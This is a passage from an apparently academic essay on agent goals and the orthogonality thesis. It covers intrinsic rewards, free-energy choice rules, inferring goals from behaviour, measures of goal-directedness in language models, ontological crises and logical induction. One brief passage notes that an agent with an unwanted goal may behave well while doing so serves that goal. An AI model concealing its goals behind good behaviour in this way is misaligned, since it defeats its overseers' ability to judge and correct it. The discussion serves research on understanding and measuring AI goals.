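For example, the potential might be the number of different squares the agent has visited. Lidayan and colleagues prove that such bonuses don't change which learning algorithms are best, judged by the reward they collect while learning. They also show that, for an ordinary learner that settles on a policy, no policy can maximise the modified reward at the expense of the real one if the potential has an upper limit and never falls. In a continuous control task, a bonus of this kind improved exploration without leading the agent away from the real goal.

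The second guarantee doesn't solve the bird's problem when it can't see the worms. A potential that never falls and has an upper limit must eventually almost stop rising, so it encourages exploration less and less, but the bird has to search again after every meal. The bird also can't represent the information it would need for a better policy, so it will never find the best one, and a guarantee about that policy is little help.

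### The price of finding a better reward

The experiments with the bird didn't count the computing time needed to find the internal reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, include it by building an agent with two parts. One plans actions, while the other tries out internal rewards for the planner and keeps those that serve the designer's reward. The agent could otherwise use the time this search takes to look further ahead.

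In a 5 × 3 version of the foraging world, the two-part agent did better with less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the conventional agent did better, and it acted optimally when it could look 11 steps ahead. In a larger world, with a more efficient planner that sampled possible futures, the conventional agent pulled ahead at about 8 milliseconds. When that planner also had to learn its model, the two-part agent did better at every time limit tested. In Othello, with both agents at the largest search settings, the two-part agent took nearly twice as long per move as the conventional agent, but it played better when both had equal time.

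A simulated taxi needed different internal rewards in different situations, so the component that chose them had to learn when to use each one. This worked when the planner had a correct model from the start, but not when it had to learn the model. The planner kept changing as it learned, which may have disrupted the component's learning.

The two-part agent pursues the designer's reward throughout and uses the internal reward only as a means. An agent that wants worms for their own sake can therefore still benefit from giving its planner a different reward, as long as it has the resources for the search. The hidden-worm experiment does not contradict the strong orthogonality thesis, even though the bird that wanted only worms ate almost none. A bird that wanted only tokens, and received one for each worm, would have got stuck in the same place. The successful bird was seeking novelty, not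 worms or payment for them, and in that world novelty happened to lead it to worms.

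## Choice with a price on deliberation: can goals and skill be told apart?

Bratman and colleagues penalized their agent for each millisecond it spent thinking. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun built a model that instead penalizes an agent for how far thinking moves it from what it would have done out of habit. The model describes an agent by a goal, a habit and a single number for its skill, and it is simple enough to show exactly when an observer can tell these apart.

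Ortega's interest in the problem began with AIXI. In *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments* (2010), he recalls being astonished by it and disappointed by attempts to scale it down. These worked only in narrow domains or on toy problems, while spiders built webs and bees found food with very limited resources.

### The price of leaving a habit

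Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, start with the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on how probable the narrower set was, that less probable sets cost more, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Suppose a robot has eight equally likely plans. Going from eight to four and then from four to two must cost as much as going straight from eight to two. The probabilities of the steps multiply while their costs add, so the cost of reaching a set with probability p has to be a logarithm:

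$$\text{cost}=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln p$$

In the model of choice, 1/β converts information into utility. The idea comes from physics. Squeezing a gas molecule into a fraction p of its box at constant temperature takes work proportional to −ln p. Turning a train around may involve just as much information but takes far more work, so each device has its own factor for converting information into work.

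Let π<sub>0</sub>(a) be the probability that the agent takes action a without deliberating, which is its default policy. Deliberation changes this to π(a). The average cost of the change is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The agent chooses π to maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,U(a)-\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

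and the solution is

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta U(a)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b \pi_0(b)\,e^{\beta U(b)}$$

We can check this by substituting the solution into the first expression, which then becomes (1/β) ln Z minus 1/β times the divergence of π from π\*. For positive β, this is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. People call this the free-energy choice rule because the first expression has the form of a free energy in physics.

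Suppose the corridor robot is in B and can move left or right. By default it moves each way half the time. Moving right is worth 1, moving left is worth 0, and β is 2.

| Policy | Expected utility | Cost of deliberation | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right half the time (default) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Right 88% of the time | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Always right | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The robot makes some mistakes because the penalty for the deliberation needed to eliminate them would exceed the gain. As β rises, this penalty shrinks and the robot approaches perfect choice. When β is zero, the robot keeps to its default, and when β is very negative, it reliably picks the worst option.

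Ortega and Braun interpret β as a resource, roughly the number of options the agent tries before choosing the best of them. In their example, an agent draws balls numbered 1 to 10 from an urn and keeps the highest number. If 0.02 is deducted for each draw, it should stop after about 35 draws. They prove that the choice rule and the best of β draws converge exponentially fast as β grows. But both converge to perfect choice, so we can infer little from this about agents that draw only a few samples. With two options that are equally likely to be drawn, an agent that takes three draws misses the better one one time in eight. Its odds of choosing the better option are 7 to 1 however large the difference in utility, whereas under the choice rule a larger difference always improves the odds.

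The model also doesn't measure computing time. For example, a robot might type random texts by default. One text in 2<sup>40</sup> begins with a given string of 40 bits, and about one in 2<sup>40</sup> has a SHA512 fingerprint that begins with 40 zero bits, so the model assigns both goals the same cost. The robot can type the given string at once, but it has to find a text with a suitable fingerprint by trial and error, which takes far longer. Ortega and Braun leave the relation between their costs and ordinary computing time or memory to future work.

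An agent that tried to calculate how much deliberation was worthwhile would face a harder problem than the one it started with. Ortega and Braun avoid this by assuming that the agent doesn't reason about its limits. In their model, the agent searches at random until its resources run out, and an observer uses the formula to describe the result. The default, β and U may therefore exist only in the observer's description and not in the agent.

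### Three robots with the same odds

Under the choice rule, the odds of moving right depend on the default odds and on the difference in utility ΔU:

$$\ln\frac{\pi(\text{right})}{\pi(\text{left})}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(\text{right})}{\pi_0(\text{left})}+\beta\,\Delta U$$

Very different robots can therefore make the same choices.

| Robot | Default odds of moving right | Utility gap | β | Odds after deliberation | Odds if β doubles |
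|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 1 to 1 | 1 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| Keen | 1 to 1 | 2 | 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 55 to 1 |
| Habitual | 7.4 to 1 | 0 | any | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |

Doubling β identifies the habitual robot, whose odds stay the same because it has nothing to gain from deliberation. If multiplying β by a known factor k changes the logarithm of the odds from L to L′, then the original βΔU is (L′ − L)/(k − 1), and the rest of L comes from the default. For instance, if doubling β raises a robot's odds from 7.4 to 20, L goes from about 2 to about 3, so the robot's goal and habit each contributed about 1 to the original L.

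An observer will rarely know by what factor a faster processor multiplies β. She can get the same information by halving the stakes, for example by tossing a coin to decide whether the robot's move will count, and telling it so in advance. The expected difference in utility is then half what it was, whatever the robot's scale. The skilled and keen robots' odds fall to 2.7, and the habitual robot's stay at 7.4. (The default must stay the same throughout.)

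No experiment of this kind separates the skilled robot from the keen one, because β and ΔU appear only as a product. One of Ortega and Braun's theorems gives the utility function that keeps behaviour fixed when β changes, which lets them give different parts of a decision tree different values of β. The new function is the old one multiplied by a constant, plus another constant. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves those constants open, so the observer loses no information about what the robot prefers. But she can't tell which of two robots is the better planner unless she fixes a common unit, such as counting the difference between being in C and being in A as 1 for both. She can still compare a single robot's β across tasks. If it chooses twice as sharply in one building as in another for the same prize, with even default odds in both, its β is twice as high in the first building.

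This ambiguity comes from treating the limit on deliberation as a price. Suppose the robot can instead move up to 0.33 nats away from its default without penalty. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) It moves right 88% of the time whether the utility gap is 1 or 2, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which of the permitted policies is best. If the observer knows the default, she can calculate the robot's capacity in nats from its behaviour, without knowing the scale of its utilities. So whether skill can be separated from strength of preference depends partly on whether deliberation has a price or a fixed limit.

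### Preferences written as predictions

Active inference, a theory of the brain and behaviour that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, has no separate utility function. The agent has a probability distribution C over what it will observe, gives high probability to the observations it prefers, and acts to make its observations fit. A utility function can be turned into such a distribution by setting

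$$C(o)=\frac{e^{U(o)}}{\sum_{o'}e^{U(o')}}$$

If being in room C is worth 2 more than being in A, and those are the only possibilities, the robot "expects" to be in C with probability 88%. The logarithms of the probabilities equal U up to an additive constant. The larger the scale of U, the sharper the distribution.

In the usual version with discrete choices, the agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, G. This is the divergence of the observations it predicts from the ones it prefers, plus a penalty for observations that leave the state of the world unclear. If we omit a term for how well each plan fits past observations, the agent chooses a plan with probability proportional to E(plan)·e<sup>−γG(plan)</sup>, where E represents habits and γ is called precision. This is the free-energy choice rule again, with E as the default, γ as β and −G as the utility. The modeller specifies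 the preferences, C, separately from how actions change the world, and can replace C without changing the predicted effects of actions. Goals and beliefs therefore remain distinct even though the preferences are written as probabilities. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) cites a 2020 result that many objectives are equivalent to minimising a divergence, including some with no connection to the free-energy principle, so being able to write an agent this way is little evidence of how it works.

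But the relabelling changes some choices. Suppose the robot can walk to C for certain or use a machine that sends it to C 88% of the time and to A otherwise. The machine's results match the robot's preferred distribution exactly, so G is 0. Walking to C scores 0.13, which is worse, so the robot is more likely to use the machine. A maximiser of the original U would walk. The active inference agent's score depends on its whole predicted distribution, so a designer who wants it to prefer reaching C for certain has to set C's preferred probability close to 1.

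### Why simplicity doesn't pick out the intended goal

The free-energy rule allows only one family of planners. Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, and they single out three degenerate pairs of planner and reward that fit any observed policy. Each has a counterpart in the free-energy rule:

- A planner that always returns the observed policy goes with a reward of zero. This is the habitual robot.
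- A planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward goes with a reward for doing what the policy does. The corresponding robot has even default odds and values moving right for its own sake, wherever that leads.
- A planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward goes with a penalty for doing what the policy does. The corresponding robot has a β of −2 and a utility gap of −1, which again gives odds of 7.4 to 1.

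The description of the true pair of planner and reward can be only slightly shorter than those of the degenerate pairs. For any pair that fits the behaviour, running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most a few lines longer than the pair's. Each degenerate pair consists of the policy plus a few lines. If the policy takes 1,000 bits and converting a pair to the policy, or the policy to a degenerate pair, adds at most 20, then every pair that fits takes at least 980 bits and the degenerate ones take at most 1,020.

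These numbers depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, a single symbol could stand for the intended pair, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which the conversions are short. Their exact length matters because under a simplicity prior like AIXI's, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, a 40-bit difference changes the relative weight by a factor of about a trillion. For the corridor robot, whose planner and goal are both a few lines long, the intended pair might well be the shortest, though nobody has calculated the margin.

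For people, Armstrong and Mindermann expect the intended pair to be longer than the degenerate ones, though they argue for this without proving it. A full account of human planning would have to specify every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A description of the policy predicts these choices but doesn't identify which are mistakes. People from different cultures disagree about that, and the same person's answer may change with the order of the questions.

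Simplicity still fails to separate goals from skill when it counts computing time as well as length, because a planner that ignores the reward runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of the planner or of the reward doesn't help either, since in each degenerate pair one of them is trivial. Requiring the two to be equally complex would exclude those pairs but not mixtures, such as a planner that ignores the reward in half the rooms and follows a list of rewarded moves in the other half.

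This matters for a machine meant to help someone by inferring her goal. If it can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, she could have a goal for which its regret is at least half the largest possible.

### What an observer can add

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding assumptions about the planner or the reward that can't be learned from observation. The most common assumption in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, is that people are noisily rational. This means they choose better actions more often, with probabilities that follow the free-energy rule with an even default and a positive β. This assumption rules out the habitual robot and the robot with the negative β. To rule out the robot that values moving right for its own sake, the observer must also assume that rewards depend on rooms, not moves. She can then watch the robot in a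 corridor where moving right leads somewhere else.

The assumption of noisy rationality fails when an agent's mistakes are systematic. Sorg's bird, which wanted only worms, kept returning to places without worms. An observer who assumed that its errors were random would conclude that it liked those places. Owain Evans and colleagues instead write particular errors into the planner, such as looking only a short way ahead or overvaluing the near future, and infer those errors together with the agent's preferences. Another project, from 2019, starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Both approaches work only if the true planner is among the candidates or close to them.

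Another proposal treats biases as the best use of limited computation, like the mail-sorting machine's five-second routine. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to apply to people. They also reject its assumption that people's goals are roughly those of evolution.

An observer can also look inside the agent for evidence of its goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls in a poker game when she has a very strong hand and Bob is playing with great confidence. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. If her program computes the odds from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chances from Bob's behaviour and calls when they look poor, she wants to flatter him. But this inference works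 only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" in her program really represents that chance, and a brain has no labelled variables.

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that they didn't learn from observation.

### Measuring goal pursuit apart from ability

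Several researchers have tried to measure how far a system pursues goals. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two explanations of a path through a small grid with four coloured balloons. One is that the path was made by a "device", which reacts to what is in front of it and to its own last move. The other is that it was made by an "agent", which heads for one of the balloons by the best route but makes mistakes at a fixed rate. The paper uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each explanation is, averaging over all possible error rates so that the agent needn't be competent.

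A path that ran in circles was classified as a device's. The odds favored an agent by about 940 to 1 for a path that went straight to the magenta balloon, and by about 98,000 to 1 for a path that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough. The less efficient path was stronger evidence of an agent because the blue balloon was so hard to reach by accident.

The method therefore tolerates random errors in planning, but not other kinds. In another test, the path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When the agents in the comparison could change goals, the path was overwhelmingly likely to come from an agent. When they had to keep one goal throughout, a device was the better explanation.

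MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score a policy by how well a utility function predicts it. They take the free-energy rule with an even default, choose the β that fits best, and compare its predictions with random guessing:

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_D\Big(\ln \pi_\beta(D)-\ln\frac{1}{n_D}\Big)\Big]$$

Here D runs over the agent's decisions, n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options in each, and π<sub>β</sub> is the predicted probability of what the agent chose, given what it could see. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Doubling the value of cheese halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged, so the score doesn't depend on the arbitrary scale of utility. It does depend on ability, since a mouse that wants cheese just as much but has a poor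 sense of smell scores lower.

All three robots with odds of 7.4 to 1 score 0.33 for the goal of moving right, including the habitual robot, which doesn't have that goal. For a single decision like this one, the score is the distance in nats from an even default. A robot that always avoided the cheese would score 0.69 too, because β may be negative. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness. They also point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the degenerate reward for doing what the policy does. They avoid this problem by leaving the agent's actions out of the utility function.

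A measure that is meant to remove ability has to estimate it separately. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\text{actual score}-\text{random score}}{\text{best score its abilities allow}-\text{random score}}$$

Suppose a language model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random towers average 15 cm, and the model measures well enough to average 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm that its measuring skills make possible. A model that measures badly and could average only 16 cm scores 1 if it reaches that average.

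Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, estimating each model's ability by testing the parts of each task separately. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most models fell short of full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a tower that somebody had specified, but did no better than the others when it also had to plan the tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat.

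This measure comes closest to separating pursuit from ability, but it does so by assuming that models try harder at small tasks than at large ones. A model that put equally little effort into every task would look less able and score 1. The measure would also make a model look unmotivated if it didn't see how the parts of a task fit together, although the logs suggest that this rarely happened. Everitt and colleagues add that training may have given the models other goals, such as keeping answers short, and a model that pursued those well would score badly on the block tasks.

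*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives two reasons for examining an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour. Consistent failure may come from a lack of ability, and an agent with an unwanted goal may behave well while doing so serves that goal. The paper combines tests in altered environments with an analysis of what the agent represents. But the researcher, like the reader of Alice's program, has to decide what each representation stands for.

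*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because any score reflects only how well some formal model fits the system. The path that changed balloons partly supports this, because its classification depended on which agents the comparison allowed. But some descriptions lead to different predictions. Someone who describes the keen robot as habitual will expect its odds to stay at 7.4 when the stakes are halved, but they will fall to 2.7. Describing the robot as skilled will never lead to a wrong prediction.

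## When better models change what a utility function refers to

The skilled robot and the keen robot value room C differently, but both have a world model in which C is a room. Similarly, for most of the agents discussed so far, the designer defines U over a list of states that stays the same while the agent learns how the states are connected. AIXI doesn't need a fixed list of states, because its utility depends only on the history of actions and percepts. But if an agent's goal is about the world, a better model may not contain the states that U assigns numbers to. An ontology is the set of things and states used to define a world model and a utility function. An agent that replaces its ontology faces what de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls an ontological crisis.

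### A wall that turns out to be a partition

Suppose the corridor robot gets a point for each step that ends in B. If it discovers that the corridor has a lamp, its three states become six, such as "in B with the lamp on". Each new state belongs to exactly one old state, so the utility function carries over without any further choices.

Now suppose the robot discovers that the wall between B and C is a folding partition. Its new model has six floor tiles and a partition that is open or closed, which makes 12 states. Tiles 1 and 2 are in A. With the partition closed, tiles 3 and 4 are in B and tiles 5 and 6 are in C. With it open, tiles 3 to 6 form one large room that the old model doesn't contain. The four states in this room have no assigned value, but the other eight do. If the program gives those four a value of 0, the robot will prefer the partition closed. If it gives them a value of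 1, the robot will value having the partition open just as much. The designer never chose between these goals, because she didn't know the wall could open.

Things get worse if none of the new states has a value. Suppose the robot is 99% sure of the new model, and the program gives every state in it the same value k. The expected utility of an action a is then

$$0.99\,k+0.01\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[U\mid a]$$

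The first term is the same for every action, so the robot ranks its actions exactly as if it were certain of the old model. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* makes the same point about AIXI-atomic, an imaginary variant of AIXI-tl that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms. Its utility function measures diamond by counting carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. When the agent sees the results of quantum experiments, the simplest explanation it can consider is that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling its webcam. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the universe outside that computer.

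According to Arbital, a realistic agent is likely to run into such problems long before it discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Asking the programmers what they meant may not help if the agent's definition of "programmer" also depends on the old ontology.

### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc proposes translating the utility function by means of a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so it gives each new state s a probability of corresponding to each old state o. The new utility is the expected old utility:

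$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{o}\phi(o\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

To choose φ, he also looks for a map in the other direction, which he writes φ<sup>−1</sup> although it need not be an exact inverse. Together, the two maps should let each model stand in for the other. If the robot translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back, it should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree on what the robot will see. Write T<sup>x</sup> for the table of where action x leads, A for the table of what the robot sees in each state, and D for the total Kullback–Leibler divergence between two tables. The maps should then minimise

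$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. (The last two terms follow de Blanc's description in words. His printed formula multiplies tables whose sizes don't match.)

De Blanc's example is an agent in a corridor that it believes to be four squares long. It can step left or right, and it sees whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. No exact translation between the two models exists, because three steps from the left end reach the right end in the old model but stop one square short in the new one. De Blanc's program started from random maps between the models and improved them step by step. The table shows the best map from ten runs and how it translates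 two goals. Only the first goal is de Blanc's.

| New square | Old square | Value for "right end" | Value for "second from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the first goal, the agent goes to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. For the second, it gets half a point for standing in the middle, which is hard to interpret but is harmless here.

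De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, it is too slow for large ones, and it assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. He leaves continuous models and time steps of different lengths to others.

Another limit would remain even with a faster program. In the four-square corridor, the right end is also the square three steps from the left end. Suppose one designer wants the robot at the end wall, and another wants it at a socket three steps from the left end. Both write the same utility function, with 1 for the fourth square and 0 for the others. In the five-square corridor, the wall and the socket are at different squares, but any method that uses only the two models and the utility function must give both designers the same answer. De Blanc's method picks the end wall because the robot can see it. To get the robot to the socket,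 the second designer would need to supply information that her utility function doesn't contain.

### Taylor's argument from ontology

Jessica Taylor uses ontological crises to argue against the strong orthogonality thesis. More intelligent agents tend to adopt more realistic ontologies, and the most natural way to write a utility function is in terms of some ontology, so Taylor concludes that intelligence and utility functions are correlated. In Taylor's example, paperclips are a natural thing to care about at roughly human intelligence but a less natural category at higher levels.

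Taylor accepts that a good translation would defeat this argument but doubts that one exists. Ideally, the new ontology is consistent with the old one and adds detail, as when the robot discovers the lamp. Taylor thinks that changes in physics have not been like this, and that carrying values across them involves some warping. One could measure the warping and minimise it, as de Blanc does, but Taylor objects that the choice of measure looks more like a preference than a requirement of rationality. The example of the two designers in the five-square corridor supports this objection. A measure that gave more weight to counting steps from the left end might suit the second designer better, and the old model doesn't determine which measure is right.

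The strong thesis is about extra difficulty, so the correlation alone doesn't refute it. Taylor would have to show that changing ontologies is harder for a robot that values being in B for its own sake than for one that earns a token for each step there. When somebody opens the partition, the second robot also has to work out which tiles still count, though it can see whether the tokens keep coming. The first robot gets no such feedback, but if its utility function doesn't specify an answer, it can't get the answer wrong by its own standard. The difficulty is mainly for a designer who wants the robot to settle the question in a particular way.

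### Rescuing the utility function

Yudkowsky replies that values should by default survive a discovery about what things are made of. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is disordered kinetic energy. They could conclude that the universe contains no real heat and despair, but Yudkowsky recommends that they accept that heat was always fast-moving particles and value those particles as they valued warmth. If X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should take over X's role in the utility function unless there is a reason against it.

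Some rescues are harder. People who had valued the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing would have to decide what to do on learning that the two have different causes. If someone had decided that heat was valuable because it was a fluid called caloric, she could go back to her original feeling about warmth and start again from there. Yudkowsky wouldn't tell her to look instead for the nearest thing to caloric, such as electricity. The corridor robot can't go back in this way if its utility function is all it has, because only its designer remembers why she wanted it in B.

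Arbital presents the rescue as advice about what to value, and doesn't predict that every agent will follow it. An agent that has stopped caring about warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, and neither wants to become the other. This supports the weak orthogonality thesis, since two agents can know the same physics and disagree about whether heat matters. But it means that knowing more physics won't make an agent rescue its old goal. Defending the strong thesis with this advice would require a procedure that finds the right Y in any model the agent might adopt, and a demonstration that the procedure is no harder to use for an agent that wants X for itself. Arbital says that nobody has even a candidate formula for this, although de Blanc's map is arguably one for small finite models.

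### Goals about the world and not the model

Another reply is that U assigns values to real situations, not to states of the model. If so, a better model only gives the agent a better idea of which situation it is in, and an ontological crisis is ordinary learning. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* describes and rejects a strict version of this view, which it calls reductive utility. In that version, each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, and a computable function assigns it a number. But whoever writes the function needs a list of possible configurations, and the next theory of physics may replace that list.

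A designer can instead specify what she wants by its relation to what the agent observes. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives an agent a period to learn a model of its environment, then has it search that model for whatever fits the specification. In one example, the agent gets a point when its action matches the one variable in the environment that its sensors don't report directly. The paper proves that this agent won't manipulate its own observations. It also acknowledges that a specification may not match any variable in the learned model. An agent meant to keep John Smith healthy, for instance, has to recognise both John Smith and health.

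A commenter on Arbital argues that such indirect descriptions largely avoid the problem, because the agent can relearn what "programmer" means after its theory of physics changes, using the same method as before. This would work if the method reliably picked out the same things under the new theory, which its supporters would have to prove. But the new theory may draw distinctions that the old examples didn't. An agent that wants diamonds and learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which is chemically like ordinary carbon but heavier, counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, where the answer depends on what one cares about even after we know which parts of a human mind the chimpanzee has.

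Jeffrey's theory does without complete worlds by giving desirabilities directly to events such as "the robot is in B". When a new model splits that event into "on tile 3" and "on tile 4", the old value limits the new ones. If being in B is worth 1 and the two tiles are equally likely, their values must average 1, but they could be 1 and 1 or 2 and 0. Someone who relies on this theory to preserve goals still has to explain why the robot should choose 1 and 1.

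### When the agent can't afford to evaluate its goal

An agent can also be unsure how good an outcome is even when its ontology is fixed and its utility function covers everything. Suppose the robot has three buttons. The first earns 1 point only if the 87,653rd digit of π is even, the second earns 1 point only if it is odd, and the third always earns 0.6 points. A robot that hasn't computed the digit might give each of the first two buttons an expected value of 0.5, and would then press the third. If it has time to compute the digit, it can press whichever of the first two buttons earns 1 point.

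The robot's behaviour has changed but its goal hasn't, because the definition of U settled the value of every button before the robot did any arithmetic. The computation only brought its estimate closer to that value. The robot would also have approved of the change in advance, since computing the digit raises its expected score from 0.6 to 1. It should be willing to give up to 0.4 points for the computing time. By contrast, the realistic agent that Everitt and colleagues describe wouldn't give up anything to have its utility function replaced, as long as nobody else could read that function.

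More computing time doesn't help with the partition in the same way. However long the robot calculates, it can't find the value of standing on tile 4 with the partition open, because U doesn't define one.

### Prices for unproved sentences

The probability of 0.5 for an even digit is hard to justify because standard probability theory requires an agent to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. If the digit is even, that follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must also be certain of every digit of π.

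*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes beliefs that can be uncertain about such facts and improve with thought. It treats each mathematical sentence as a share worth $1 if true and nothing if false. The agent's probabilities on day n are the prices at which it will buy or sell shares that day. Meanwhile, a theorem prover slowly adds to a list of proved sentences. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader that computes each day's trades in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss.

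They prove that a program can meet this condition, and many other properties follow from the condition. If very late digits of π are hard to predict, the inductor learns to give each one a 10% chance of being a 7 long before it can compute them. If a price kept rising and falling by a substantial amount, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must eventually settle.

Some sentences are undecidable, meaning the axioms can neither prove nor refute them. If the shares paid out only on proof, the price would measure the chance of a proof. As *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains, logical induction instead values shares by considering every assignment of truth values consistent with what the prover has shown so far. This keeps the sum of the prices of a sentence and its negation close to $1, even if neither is ever proved.

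The price of an undecidable sentence can't fall to zero in the limit. Suppose a trader has $1. She spends 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. She never spends more than her dollar, but if the price kept falling toward zero, she would collect an unlimited number of shares, each of which might be worth $1. The inductor must prevent this. The same argument applied to the sentence's negation keeps the sentence's price below $1.

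These results are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the result would still count as a logical inductor. Their program also uses its resources inefficiently. It doesn't choose actions, so it models an agent's beliefs, not a complete agent.

### Does anything in a logical inductor stay fixed?

Taylor, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, also uses it against orthogonality. In every logical inductor, the prices of provable sentences converge to 1 and those of refutable sentences to 0. The prices of undecidable sentences can settle at different numbers in different inductors, much as agents can have different values. Taylor argues that the inductor still doesn't divide into a part that converges with enough thought and a value-like part that thinking leaves alone, because nobody can tell in general which sentences are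 undecidable, and even the prices of those sentences keep changing as the inductor makes them consistent with one another.

But a change in price need not be a change in anything like a goal. According to *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), an inductor's price today is close to its expectation of the price on any chosen later day, with an error that approaches zero over time. The inductor also learns to trust its later beliefs, with some technical exceptions. In this respect it resembles the robot with the three buttons, which welcomes the result of a longer calculation.

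One reader replied to Taylor that the strong thesis already allows for undecidable questions, because a goal is itself harder if the best way to pursue it depends on an undecidable sentence. Suppose a robot gets a point for choosing a program that never stops, and one of the candidates never stops although the axioms can't prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor will always give some probability to that program stopping eventually, though it comes to give very little probability to the program stopping within any reasonable time. A robot that chose such programs only to earn a token would be just as uncertain, so the uncertainty doesn't make the goal harder to pursue for its own sake than for a reward. Taylor answered that the argument opposes both strong orthogonality and the idea that all values converge, which is true but doesn't address the reader's objection.

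The reply assumes that the goal has a definite meaning, but Taylor's other example drops this assumption. In it, the designer adds a new symbol for utility to the inductor's language and lets the inductor form beliefs about it. With more computation, those beliefs become more consistent and more plausible by the inductor's own standards, and Taylor regards this as a change in what the symbol means. The goal in this example does not exist apart from the beliefs, so the difficulty cannot be attributed to a separate goal.

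The designer can instead give the symbol some meaning by adding an axiom such as "each step that ends in B is worth 1", and the price of that sentence will go to $1. Adding a sentence of arithmetic this way would usually be risky, because the existing axioms might refute it. But no existing axiom mentions the new symbol, so she only has to keep her own axioms consistent with one another. The inductor's later reasoning can then change its beliefs only about what she left open. If her axioms don't say whether the large room counts as B when the partition is open, the price of "it counts as B" will settle strictly between $0 and $1, at a level that depends on how she wrote the program. A robot that acted on this price would treat her omission as a fact about the world that it hadn't yet discovered.

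## The dispute over the strong orthogonality thesis

The dispute over the strong orthogonality thesis is about whether wanting a goal for its own sake makes an agent harder to build or run. It concerns goals that are clear enough to plan for, unlike the incomplete goal of the robot whose axioms didn't cover the large room. Critics and defenders often mean different things by "harder". A critic may doubt that a certain agent could exist at all, expect it to need a longer program or more running time, or think it unlikely to arise. For example, an agent could be very unlikely to arise by accident but still be easy to build on purpose.

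### Yudkowsky's case

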